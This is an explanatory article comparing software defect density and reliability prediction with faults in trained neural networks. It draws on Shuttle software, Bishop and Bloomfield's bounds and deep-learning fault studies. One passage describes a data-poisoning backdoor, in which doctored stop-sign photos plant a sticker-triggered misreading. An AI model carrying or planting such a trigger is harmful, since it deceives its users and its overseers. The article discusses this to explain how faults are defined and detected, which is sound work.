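# Does defect-density reasoning transfer from written code to trained neural networks?

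## What is defect density, and why compare a neural network with code?

Defect density measures software quality as the number of faults in a program divided by the program's size, usually in thousands of lines of code (KLOC). Software engineers use it to compare programs, decide which parts of a system need more testing, and estimate how many faults remain after testing. People write this software line by line, whereas a neural network gets its behaviour from an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, some people still cite the record of ordinary software to argue that networks must be full of hidden faults, while others deny that this record has any bearing on networks.

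### Faults and failures

A failure is an event in which a system, given some input, does not do what its users or designers require. A fault is the lasting cause inside the system, which produces failures whenever an input activates it. Engineers also call a fault a "defect", an "error" or, informally, a "bug". Residual faults are those still present after testing and release.

Take a two-line function in the programming language Python, meant to decide whether a year is a leap year:

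```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second line returns "true" when the year is divisible by 4. In the Gregorian calendar, though, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so the function gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100. Those wrong answers are failures, and the fault that causes them is the missing century rule. The fault is always in the code, but it causes no failures for years from 1901 to 2099.

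The number of faults counted in the function depends on how it is repaired. A programmer who knows the whole rule can fix it with one change, and the project's log then contains one fault. A programmer who remembers only that century years are not leap years fixes 1900 and 2100 but breaks 2000 and has to make a second change, so the log contains two. In *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, Cobb and Mills (1990) argue more generally that faults, unlike failures, are imprecise, because developers count faults by the changes they make to try to prevent the failures users observe. Five altered places in the code therefore count as five faults, whether or not the alterations work.

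### How engineers count faults

Developers find defects in three main ways. They inspect the requirements, design or code, they test the program by comparing its output with what it should be, or they trace the causes of failures that users report after release. A defect density can count defects found in any of these ways. The definition at CMCrossroads, a website for software developers, allows a count of the defects found since a module was created, during one inspection, or since the program went to the customer. It also allows size to be measured in function points (a measure of how much a program does for its user) instead of lines of code.

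Two firms with equally good code can therefore report very different defect densities. According to Jones's *Software Quality Metrics* (2021), many companies start counting only when testing starts, so their figures leave out faults in the requirements and the design. (Jones also objects to dividing by lines of code, because it hides the economic value of high quality.) By contrast, the team that wrote the flight software for NASA's Space Shuttle recorded every fault anyone recognised at any stage, including those that inspectors found before the software could be run. The team also noted how long each fault had been there and why nobody had caught it sooner, according to the National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996).

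A low count is ambiguous for the same reason. According to an IEEE guide quoted in Yegor Bugayenko's lecture slides, *Defects Density*, a low value may mean that the product is good or that the inspectors did a bad job, and a manager who sees one should examine the inspection process before treating it as good news.

From 1988, NASA paid a second contractor to check the Space Shuttle's software, although the developer already had its own separate verification staff. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) reviews the 777 issues that the second contractor had raised by mid-1999. Of the 164 more serious issues, 80 led to an actual or planned change in the software, including 13 that could have endangered a mission, so even a very careful developer had missed problems. The other 84 led to no change. Some were tests that the developer had to explain or rerun,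 and in others the documents were unclear but the code was right. The extra checking therefore added faults to the count, along with suspected faults that the two teams had to discuss and remove.

Time matters as much as diligence. Someone who counted only field reports would give the leap-year function a clean record for 199 years.

### Published densities

Published figures range from tens of faults per KLOC to a few thousandths of a fault per KLOC. The figures in the table come from Cobb and Mills; Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete* (2004), as Bugayenko quotes it; a rule of thumb that Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave in the magazine *ERCIM News*; and Charles Fishman's article about the Shuttle programmers, *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996).

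| Software | What the figure counts | Faults per KLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice (Cobb and Mills) | fixes to the code | 20 to 60 |
| Limit for statistical quality control (Cobb and Mills) | fixes to the code | about 5 |
| Industry average (McConnell, in Bugayenko) | errors in delivered software | 1 to 25 |
| Microsoft (McConnell, in Bugayenko) | defects in released products | 0.5 |
| Industry rule of thumb (Holzmann) | defects left after all reviews and tests | about 1 |
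| Exceptional effort (Holzmann) | defects left after all reviews and tests | about 0.1 |
| Shuttle flight software (*They Write the Right Stuff*) | errors in one version | about 0.002 |

The top and bottom rows measure different things. Cobb and Mills count repairs, most of which developers make long before release, and Holzmann counts the defects that remain. McConnell's figures for Microsoft show how far the two can differ within one company, with 10 to 20 defects per KLOC during in-house testing and 0.5 per KLOC in the released product.

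Cobb and Mills intended their limit of five for Cleanroom engineering. In this method, developers argue mathematically that their code is correct and never run it, while a separate team runs it on random samples of expected use and estimates the average time between failures. That estimate assumes the development process is under control, and in Cobb and Mills's limited experience the assumption held up to about five fixes per KLOC. They cite no survey for the figure of 20 to 60, and they were promoting Cleanroom. McConnell's range for delivered software is wide enough to be compatible with that figure.

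The often-quoted defect density of the Shuttle software can correctly be given as 0.002 or 2.5 faults per KLOC, depending on which lines and defects are counted. Fishman reported that the last three versions, each 420,000 lines long, had one error each, that the last eleven had 17 in total, and that commercial programs of equivalent complexity would have 5,000. That is 0.002 faults per KLOC for the Shuttle and about 12 for commercial programs. But most of each version was old code that had already been through years of checking. Zelkowitz and Rus put the new or changed code at about 45,000 lines per release, and dividing by that instead raises the density ninefold. Including defects found earlier in development raises it far more. The developer logged defects from the moment a new module joined a build, and over nine releases it logged roughly 1,000 in about 400,000 new or changed lines,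 or about 2.5 per KLOC.

The Shuttle software was not perfect, although Fishman called it that and Cobb and Mills wrote that no flight had shown a defect. A later column in Communications of the ACM calls such claims untrue. It reports that errors did occur in flight and that some kept missions from fully achieving their objectives, although none led to the loss of a Shuttle. Zelkowitz and Rus counted 17 errors of the most severe class, which could cause loss of control or an explosion, in released versions of the software. Fishman's 17 is a different count, covering errors of every kind in eleven versions. Ten of the 17 severe errors flew, nine of them before the second contractor began work and the tenth in code that never ran.

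Newer figures exist, but they are based on a looser count. In February 2024 Bugayenko divided the number of issues recorded for six of his own open-source projects by each project's size. Five had between 40 and 68 issues per KLOC, and the sixth, a thousand-line style sheet, had 227. These are not defect densities in the table's sense, because an issue may be a feature request or a question.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

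A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its architecture is the fixed form of the calculation. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, replaces negative results with zero, and passes the output to the next layer. With random weights, the network's output is meaningless. Training is the search for weights that make it useful. This requires data, such as a million correctly labeled photographs, and a loss, a formula that expresses the gap between the network's outputs and the desired ones as a single number, where smaller is better.

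The search goes in small steps. The training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss *L*. A procedure named backpropagation then works out, for every weight *w*, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Finally the program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η*, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times with fresh batches. For a large language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next word fragment. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers.

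No one decides what a given weight should be. Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) centres on this point and treats networks as a new kind of program. In Karpathy's account, the programmer states a goal and supplies a rough skeleton, and the computer searches possible programs for one that works. The dataset and architecture correspond to source code, training corresponds to the compiler that turns it into something a machine can run, and the weights are the result. Karpathy wrote of networks with millions of weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion.

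A neural network can make the same mistake as the leap-year function. Suppose someone trains a network on every year from 1901 to 2099, each with its correct label. The rule "divisible by four" fits all 199 examples, so the network could get every one of them right and still classify 2100 as a leap year. The function fails because its second line is missing a condition, but the network has no corresponding line.

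Much of any AI product is still ordinary code. Programmers write the software that loads the data, computes the gradients, serves the model to users, screens its outputs and connects it to other tools. Defect density applies to this software as it does to any other. The code that runs the network itself can be quite small, because a typical network consists mostly of two operations. As Karpathy points out, it is much easier to guarantee that two operations are correct than to guarantee the same of a large program.

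For the weights, both the defect count and the size it is divided by are in doubt. Weights have no lines of code to measure their size. They also have no altered lines to count, because engineers who find that a network fails on some rare kind of case do not normally edit the weights. They add labelled examples of that kind and train again. The weights also can't be fully separated from the code, because faults in the code can affect them. An inspector could find a mistake in the code that prepares the training labels, and a programmer could fix it in a minute, but weights trained on the wrong labels would still be affected until someone retrained the network.

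### Two arguments from the record of software

The pessimistic argument is that even the best programmers leave some defects, and larger programs contain more of them. Holzmann wrote that with exceptional effort a team can reach about one residual defect in ten thousand lines, but that nobody knows how to reliably reach zero in a large application. He put the software of the first moon landing at the equivalent of perhaps 7,500 lines, and expected 5 to 10 million for a return to the moon. At his best rate, the first program would contain about one residual defect, and a program of 7.5 million lines would contain 750. He thought most would be benign, but any one of them might end the mission. His industry's record supports this worry. Lorraine Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* collects 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023.

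Pessimists about AI extend this reasoning to neural networks. A large network is far bigger than the Shuttle software, and nobody wrote it. The Shuttle teams found faults by comparing code they could read with requirements they had agreed in great detail. A network's developers have no readable code to check and, for most of what the network does, no requirements to check it against. Testing is a poor substitute. The National Research Council observed that engineers would have to test a program for much longer than its working life to demonstrate a failure probability of one in ten million per hour or lower, which is why the Shuttle's managers also relied on a controlled process of writing and checking code. The pessimists argue that if the Shuttle teams still left faults behind with all those advantages, a larger system that its makers understand less must contain many more, and that one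 fault could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the system has enough power over the world.

The optimistic argument denies that defect rates in written code can be extended to neural networks. Code is brittle because it consists of exact instructions, most of them necessary, and a single wrong character can bring down the whole program. On this view, learned systems are not brittle in this way. Much of the support comes from *Software 2.0*, though Karpathy was writing about engineering, not catastrophe. An engineer can remove half the channels of an image network (the parallel streams of numbers in its layers), retrain it, and get a network that runs twice as fast and works "a bit worse". Nobody can expect a similar result from deleting half of a C++ program. Unintended infinite loops and memory leaks, which are familiar faults in written code, hardly arise in neural networks. Training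 also adjusts behaviour directly, over a very large number of cases, whereas a programmer writes instructions and hopes that the behaviour follows. If faults in code come from the difficulty of getting every instruction right, there is no reason to expect a system that nobody built out of instructions to have faults at the same rate, or at any rate that could be estimated from the Shuttle's software.

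This conclusion means only that the history of software is weak evidence about neural networks, not that networks are safe. Karpathy himself listed ways networks go wrong that have no close parallel in code. They can silently absorb biases from their training data, and they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer. He added that it is very hard to tell how a trained network does what it does.

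Both sides can accept every figure in the table. They disagree about whether any large artefact that its makers do not fully understand will have faults, or whether faults result from writing behaviour down one instruction at a time.

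## How does a count of faults predict failures in written code?

A program's defect density does not determine how often it will fail, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. A leap-year function that wrongly treats 1900 and 2100 as leap years might fail daily in an archive of documents from 1900, but never in a payroll program retired before 2100. To turn a count of fifty faults into a failure rate, engineers would need to know how often each fault causes a failure, which they cannot measure for faults they have not found.

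### From a count to a worst case

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) deal with the unknown failure rates by calculating the worst case. Developers will probably have already found and removed the faults that cause frequent failures. Faults that cause failures very rarely may well remain, but they add little to the failure rate. The most damaging faults cause failures at a rate between these extremes, and that rate depends only on how long the program has already run.

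Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate of *r* per hour of use, and developers remove it as soon as it causes one. (A program always fails in the same way on exactly the same input and internal state. The randomness comes from not knowing when a user will bring them about.) The probability that the fault is still there after *t* hours is exp(−*rt*), where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The fault can only cause failures if it is still there, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *t* hours is

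*r* · exp(−*rt*)

When *r* is small, this product is small because the fault rarely causes failures. When *r* is large, the product is small because the fault has almost certainly gone. To find the peak, differentiate with respect to *r*, which gives (1 − *rt*) · exp(−*rt*). This is zero when *r* = 1/*t*, and putting that rate back into the product gives 1/(*et*). No fault can contribute more than this on average, whatever its rate, so *N* faults together give

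failure rate after *t* hours ≤ *N*/(*et*)

Turned upside down, the formula gives a mean time to failure of at least *et*/*N*. Here is what four different faults would contribute after 10,000 hours of use:

| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it is still there | Expected failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
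| once in 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| once in 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

By Holzmann's rule of thumb of one residual fault per thousand lines, a program of 50,000 lines has 50 faults, so *N* is 50. After 10,000 hours of use, with every discovered fault repaired, the failure rate is at most 50/(2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.0018 per hour. The mean time to failure is therefore at least about 544 hours. In the worst case, each of the 50 faults initially causes failures at an average rate of one per 10,000 hours, and about 18 faults remain.

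The bound applies to an average over many such programs, so a particular program can be worse. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give the example of a program whose single fault has the worst possible failure rate. In 63% of cases developers have already removed the fault, and the program never fails again. The fault remains in the other 37%, where the program's failure rate is nearly three times the bound.

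By the same formula, guaranteeing a very low failure rate takes an impractically long period of earlier use. Engineers often quote a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for airliners. To guarantee that rate, the program with 50 faults would need 18.4 billion hours of earlier use, or about 2.1 million years on one machine. A program with a single fault would still need about 42,000 years.

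For small programs, the 2002 paper suggests arguing instead that there is probably no fault at all. If nine out of ten programs built in a certain way are free of faults, a program built that way has at most a 10% chance of ever failing. But someone still has to justify the figure of nine out of ten.

### Comparison with recorded failures

Bishop and Bloomfield checked their bound against several sets of failure data. The cleanest came from PODS, an experiment with three separately written versions of one program. The experimenters ran the versions side by side on random inputs from a fixed distribution and corrected a fault whenever the outputs disagreed. Treated as a single program, the three versions contained 31 distinct faults. Most of the observed times to failure were longer than the bound for 31 faults. One was far shorter, and it came from a fault that an earlier correction had introduced.

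The industrial data were messier. In two data sets collected by the reliability researcher John Musa, the mean time to failure varied widely and sometimes fell below the bound, though it agreed with the bound reasonably well in the longer term. For one generation of the Tropico-R telephone switch, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the bound. It dropped again after extensive use, apparently because the company was installing switches at new sites, where customers used them differently.

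These comparisons support predicting a failure rate from a count of faults, but they do not test whether anyone can estimate that count accurately beforehand. For PODS, Bishop and Bloomfield used the number of faults that the experiment had found. For the industrial systems, they increased the number of known faults by about half. A company about to release a program has neither figure and would have to estimate *N* from something else, such as the number of lines of code. Bishop and Bloomfield also acknowledge that much of their data came from high-volume industrial products, where their assumptions are most likely to hold.

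The bound is exact only when every fault has the same failure rate. If the faults' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, from (say) one failure an hour to one in 100,000 hours, the true failure rate is about a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield expected the bound to be pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software. They made a closer prediction for the telephone switch by also using its measured initial failure rate, which was about one failure a day. They could then predict the later rate, about one failure a year, to within a factor of three.

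### Reliability growth models

Most methods of predicting software failures start from the failures themselves. A reliability growth model is a formula for how the failure rate falls as developers find and repair faults. One of the earliest and simplest is the model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972. It assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, that each fault causes failures at the same rate *φ*, and that every repair works. After *k* repairs,

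failure rate = *φ* · (*N* − *k*)

Each repair therefore lowers the failure rate by the same amount. Suppose a program failed about once every 200 hours when testing began, and about once every 400 hours after 25 repairs. The failure rate has halved, so on this model the 25 repairs removed half of the faults. This means the program began with 50 faults, each causing a failure about once in 10,000 hours. In practice, analysts choose the values of *N* and *φ* that make the whole series of times between failures most probable.

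The growth model needs a record of failures, from which it can estimate the number of faults. The *N*/(*et*) bound does not use that record, but it needs an estimate of the number of faults as an input.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe reliability growth models as the most mature way to assess a program's dependability. They warn that no single model is accurate for every program and that nobody can tell in advance which will suit a new one. But engineers can run several models on the same program's data and see which best predicted its later failures. Littlewood and Strigini thought this check made accurate predictions possible in many cases, as long as the required reliability was modest and the tests resembled real use.

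### Five assumptions

Predicting failures from the size of a program, and expecting them to become rarer with repair, takes five assumptions:

1. The program contains a finite number of separate faults, which someone could in principle count.
2. The number of faults is roughly proportional to the size of the program.
3. The operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions the program meets in use, stays the same.
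4. A repair removes the fault that caused the failure and leaves the other faults as they were.
5. Someone recognises each failure, by comparing what the program did with a specification of what it should do.

The bound depends on every assumption except proportionality to size, which matters only when engineers estimate *N* from the number of lines. In their 2002 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that no two faults cause failures on the same input, so that the faults' failure rates add up.

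The argument works only if the number of faults is finite. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a program with infinitely many faults, each of which almost never causes a failure. Developers could repair faults in this program indefinitely without changing its failure rate.

### Very rare faults

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data on how often the faults in several of the company's large software products caused problems for customers. According to Littlewood and Strigini's summary of his results, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

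Suppose that 17 of the 50 faults in the earlier example are of this kind. Together they cause one failure in about 294 years. Repairing all 17 would cut the defect density by a third, but users would notice no difference. After 10,000 hours, the bound on each of these faults' failure rates is about 1,600 times the actual rate.

Adams concluded that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from a small number of faults that caused frequent problems and that users found early in the product's life. For most faults found after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait for a problem before installing the fix, since a fix can introduce an error. This advice depends on the number of users, though. If 1.8 million copies of a program run day and night, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine will appear somewhere about once a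 day.

Jelinski and Moranda's assumption that all faults have the same rate is therefore badly wrong for such software. Littlewood and Strigini show the effect of unequal faults in failure data from the testing of a command and control system. They used a growth model to estimate the mean time to failure after every tenth failure from the 40th to the 130th. Four of their ten rows are enough to show the pattern:

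| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Total test time rose almost twelvefold, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The repairs between the 40th and 50th failures lowered the estimated failure rate nearly five times as much as the repairs between the 120th and 130th. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that faults with high failure rates tend to be found first. As testing goes on, the remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing them lowers the failure rate less. They caution that the table comes from one program and one model, but report that they consistently see the same pattern in their own work.

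Diminishing returns are compatible with the bound. At the 130th failure, total test time was about 70 times the mean time to failure. For the bound to hold, the program must have started with at least 70 × *e* faults, or about 190. On that reasoning, if each failure had led to one successful repair, at least 60 faults remained after 130 failures.

In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield suggest why the failure rates of faults differ so much. A program branches repeatedly as it runs, and a line reached only after ten unlikely branches will hardly ever run. The chance of reaching a line is the product of the chances of the branches leading to it. Products of many varying numbers tend towards a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and the numbers themselves can span many powers of ten.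 Faults scattered at random through the code would then have failure rates with the same spread.

They tested this on a program of about 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used to prepare data for an antenna array. They measured 28 of its known faults and found them in code that ran about as often as the rest, though a statistical test on so few faults could have missed a difference. A log-normal curve also fits Adams's data better than the curve he used. For complex software with a typical spread of rates, the extra assumption makes the bound two or three times less pessimistic. In the example with 50 faults, the guaranteed mean time to failure could rise from 544 hours to about 1,500.

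### Estimating the number of faults from size

The log-normal paper also notes that published estimates of *N* typically rise fairly linearly with the number of lines of code. The evidence that such estimates are accurate for a particular program is much weaker.

In *Software metrics*, Fenton and Neil (1999) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that nobody can predict defects accurately from size and complexity alone. They also discussed a study of two releases of a large commercial system, in which Fenton and a colleague recorded the faults found in several hundred modules before and after release. The number of lines was a reasonable guide to how many faults a module had, but a very poor guide to its fault density. Large modules had more faults because of their size, and dividing by size did not show which modules were badly written.

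The comparison between faults found before and after release raised an even bigger problem for using defect density to predict failures. Testers found almost all the pre-release faults in modules that later showed almost no faults in use. A manager who rewrote the modules with the highest defect density before release would have rewritten some of the best ones. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had put more effort into some modules than others and removed the faults they found there. They could not check this because nobody had recorded the testing effort, and they did not claim that other systems would show the same pattern.

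In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models*, Fenton and Neil criticize predictions made before a program is in use because the relationship between defects and failures is unknown, a problem that Adams's rare faults make much worse. They accept that growth models can be accurate once there is a reasonable amount of failure data from representative use.

*Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (2000) studied a very large, long-lived system and found that the number of times people had changed a module predicted its faults better than its number of lines did. Two modules of equal length could therefore have very different fault estimates.

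Later work has not closed the gap. *1970s the founding decade of software reliability research* (2024), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, offers little on what is now known about faults and lines of code. It reports that researchers have debunked the idea of a function length that minimises faults, and that people seem no nearer to understanding what makes software reliable than they were at the end of the 1970s. Another post on the blog, The Shape of Code (2026), attributes much of this lack of progress to missing information about users. Users report the faults, but researchers can rarely find out how many users there are or what they do with the program.

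RTCA publishes the main American standard for airborne software. The current version, DO-178C (2011), offers no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or its defect detection rate, because RTCA judged that the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed". RTCA also warns engineers not to convert the standard's levels of development rigour into failure rates. Daniels and Tudor (2022) quote the relevant passages in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. IEC 61508, a safety standard for industrial equipment, does recommend a statistical method, probabilistic testing, which measures failures directly instead of inferring them from a count of faults.

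Daniels and Tudor defend the aviation approach by its results. In nearly thirty years, they write, no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements. That is good evidence that the process works for aircraft, but it is also a statistical argument from past use, which they distrust elsewhere in the same paper. (Tudor's company also sells a tool for mathematically checking software, the method they recommend instead of reliability models.)

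### Changing use, faulty repairs and missed failures

Daniels and Tudor object to reliability models mainly because a program's chance of failing can vary from run to run. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February and starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has run for 35,040 hours without failing, and it fails the next day. With one fault and 35,040 hours of use, the *N*/(*et*) bound would give a mean time to failure of at least 95,000 hours, or nearly eleven years.

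Bishop and Bloomfield have a partial answer. Suppose a program has *P* modes of use, with the faults divided equally among them, and its users divide their total time *t* equally too. When users enter a new mode, the failure rate may jump, because earlier use has not tested the code there. Once they have used every mode, each contains at most *N*/*P* faults and has had *t*/*P* hours of use. The two *P*s cancel, and the bound is *N*/(*et*) again. For inputs that repeat in a cycle, the bound should hold once the program has run for much longer than one cycle. Four years of use is not much longer than the leap-year cycle, so the example does not refute them, but it shows that engineers have to know which cycles matter before they can trust the bound.

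A lasting change of use is harder to deal with. According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers could not convert a reliability figure from one environment to another because they had no measure of how demanding an environment is. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose software had worked on Ariane 4.

A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm this can do, since the new fault might cause failures far more often than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure from it. Bishop and Bloomfield reply that the expected harm shrinks over time. A fault introduced at time *c* contributes at most 1/(*e*(*t* − *c*)) to the expected failure rate at a later time *t*, because it remains in the software only if it has caused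 no failure since *c*.

Suppose that in the program with 50 faults, a repair after 9,000 hours replaces one fault with another. At 10,000 hours the new fault has been in use for only 1,000 hours, so the limit on its failure rate is ten times that of any other fault, and the guaranteed mean time to failure falls from 544 hours to 461. At 100,000 hours the guarantee is about 5,426 hours, compared with 5,437 without the bad repair. Both papers can therefore be right, because one bad fix hardly matters in the long run but can matter to passengers on the first flight after it. The reply also depends on bad repairs being occasional. If developers keep adding faults as fast as they remove them, the program will always contain new faults that have hardly been tested in use.

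The remaining assumption is that someone recognises each failure. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before developers identify and correct it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(*et*). With *d* equal to 5, the guarantee of 544 hours falls to 109. If nobody recognises a certain kind of failure, developers never correct the fault behind it, and further use gives no assurance about that fault.

Even in a controlled experiment, it can be hard to determine the right output. To measure the failure rates of the faults in the space agency's program, Bishop and Bloomfield compared faulty versions with a version that had all the known faults removed. But the corrected version crashed in about 1% of the tests. They could not identify the cause, so they left those tests out.

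The specification itself may be wrong. Daniels and Tudor describe an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because the ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft after landing, deployed late. The requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight, and the software followed those requirements exactly. An inspector comparing the code with its specification would therefore have found no fault.

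## What could count as a fault in a trained network?

An inspector who compares a program with its specification looks for a line that does something the specification rules out. A wrong output is good evidence that such a line exists, but it is much weaker evidence of a fault in a neural network, because networks are expected to make some mistakes. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (Morovati, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) states that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) gives as the reason that no network can guarantee a correct answer for every input.

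In *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023) promote a debugging tool with an invented example that also shows the difficulty of deciding what counts as a fault. An engineer named Courtney trains a small network to predict, from three edge lengths, whether a mold will produce a usable epoxy triangle. The network gets two of six test cases right. The tool points her to the last layer, where she has chosen the wrong activation function (the fixed formula a layer applies to its results). After she corrects it, the network gets four of six right, which satisfies her company because it needed only 60%.

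The wrong activation function was plainly a fault. But two of the six answers are still wrong after Courtney corrected it, and there is nothing else in the story for Courtney to correct.

### Faults in the training program

Many of the faults that engineers report in deep-learning systems are mistakes in something a person wrote or chose. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues sorted such mistakes into 92 types. They read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and forum discussions, of which 149 concerned faults specific to deep learning, and interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who supplied 226 more examples. Without the interviews they would have missed 27 of the 92 types. In a survey of 21 other developers, at least half had met 13 of the 15 broader categories. The figure of 92 is a count of kinds of mistake, not the number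 of mistakes in a typical project. Ordinary bugs seem to be far more common than faults specific to deep learning. In an early random sample of 100 reports and code changes from deep-learning projects, 97 were not specific to deep learning.

Morovati and colleagues reproduce a typical case from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. A developer complained of "bad performance" from a network that had to choose among several classes. Her program used a loss meant for yes-or-no questions and the wrong measure of accuracy, but it didn't crash. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022) write in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* that the vast majority of bugs in training programs are silent in this way, because the program runs to the end and produces a model.

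A person can point to these faults, count them and correct them, so defect density applies to them as it does to any other code. But failures are harder to trace to them. The missing century rule in the leap-year function causes failures for 1900 and 2100 but for no other nearby years. A badly chosen learning rate can make the whole network worse, and nobody can say which of its wrong answers are due to the learning rate. Hashemifar and colleagues list eight symptoms of trouble in a network, such as neurons that never activate and weights that stop changing. A bad learning rate can cause seven of them, and most of those seven can also come from several other mistakes.

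Even the records of these faults are poor. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, checked five collections that researchers use to test debugging tools. Of the 305 faults they could assess, only 47 used realistic data and matched the original report in code, repair and training data. When they relaxed the data conditions for one class of fault, they had 90 to try and reproduced 49. Any estimate of the typical number of faults per training program would start from these collections.

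### Faults in the data and in what the network learned

Humbatova and colleagues point out that the code that builds a network can be free of bugs while the network still misbehaves, for instance because the training examples were unrepresentative. Some faults in data are easy to define. A photograph of a cat labeled "dog" counts as one fault, and an inspector with enough time could count every such error.

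Missing data is a harder case. A network trained on the years from 1901 to 2099 might wrongly classify 2100 as a leap year, although all its labels were right. Jahangirova and colleagues define a deep-learning fault as behaviour that is inadequate for the task and results from a human error in developing or training the model. By this definition, the network has a fault if its users schedule bond payments into the next century, because leaving out 2100 was then an error, but the same network with the same weights has no fault if they run a payroll that will close in 2060. The definition suits a manager who wants to know what to do differently next time, but it makes a fault depend on the developers and their purposes, so nobody could find one by examining the network alone.

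### Four candidate definitions

To predict failures from a number of learned faults, engineers would need something they can count, that causes failures, and that they can remove. The missing century rule in the leap-year function passes all three tests. Here is how four candidates for a learned fault do:

| Candidate | Can engineers count it? | Does it cause failures? | Can they remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
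| A wrong output | Yes, but more tests give more of them | No, it is the failure | By further training, which also affects other inputs |
| A failure region | Only after someone draws its borders | No, it is where the failures happen | In part, by training on examples from it |
| A cluster of similar failures | Yes, at whatever fineness they choose | Only if the failures share a cause | In part |
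| A set of weights whose change removes the failures | Not uniquely, because many sets would do | Yes | Yes, by definition |

Treating each wrong output as a fault makes the reasoning circular, because faults are counted to predict failures and a wrong output is already a failure. The count also grows with the number of tests. A network that is wrong 5% of the time has about 50 such faults after 1,000 tests and about 500 after 10,000, even though the network hasn't changed.

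A failure region, a set of inputs on which a system fails for the same reason, looks more promising. It exists whether or not anyone has tested it, and engineers can ask how often users' inputs will fall in it. The leap-year function and the leap-year network may even have the same region, century years that are not divisible by 400. But in the function, the missing rule determines exactly which years are in the region. If a network overlooks cyclists at night, a tester has to decide whether the region is "night", "cyclists at night" or "cyclists at night in the rain", because the network contains no line of code that determines the answer.

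The definition by weights comes closest to Cobb and Mills's practice of counting faults in code by the changes that developers make. It also identifies a cause, in the sense that changing these weights stops the failures. The trouble is in the counting. To make a network recognise a particular stop sign, an engineer could raise some weights in the last layer, or lower others in the first, or nudge every weight slightly, as training does. Each of these is a repair, and they have no agreed number of parts. (Whether behavioural bugs nevertheless tend to have a compact place in the weights is a matter for experiment.)

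Deliberate sabotage is the exception. Suppose someone slips doctored photographs into the training data so that the network misreads any stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. This adds one fault by any sensible count, because there is one trigger and one planted behaviour. Hashemifar and colleagues include such "neural Trojans" among their eight symptoms. A learned fault can therefore be well defined, at least when someone planted it deliberately and knows what it is.

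### Counting faults by clustering failures

Researchers generally count faults that nobody planted by clustering a network's errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, did this for six combinations of an image network and a dataset. For each combination, they collected every training and test image that the network misclassified. They used a separate, ready-made image network to turn each image into 512 numbers describing its appearance, then added the image's true class and the wrong class the tested network had chosen. They compressed these lists and ran a clustering program that looks for dense groups and discards isolated points. They counted each group as one fault.

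| Network and images | Misclassified images | Clusters | Images per cluster (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 9,270 | 85 | 109 |
| LeNet-1, handwritten digits | 11,296 | 137 | 82 |
| LeNet-4, clothing | 6,793 | 141 | 48 |
| LeNet-5, house numbers | 3,160 | 147 | 21 |
| ResNet20, everyday objects | 3,575 | 177 | 20 |
| 12-layer network, everyday objects | 2,880 | 187 | 15 |

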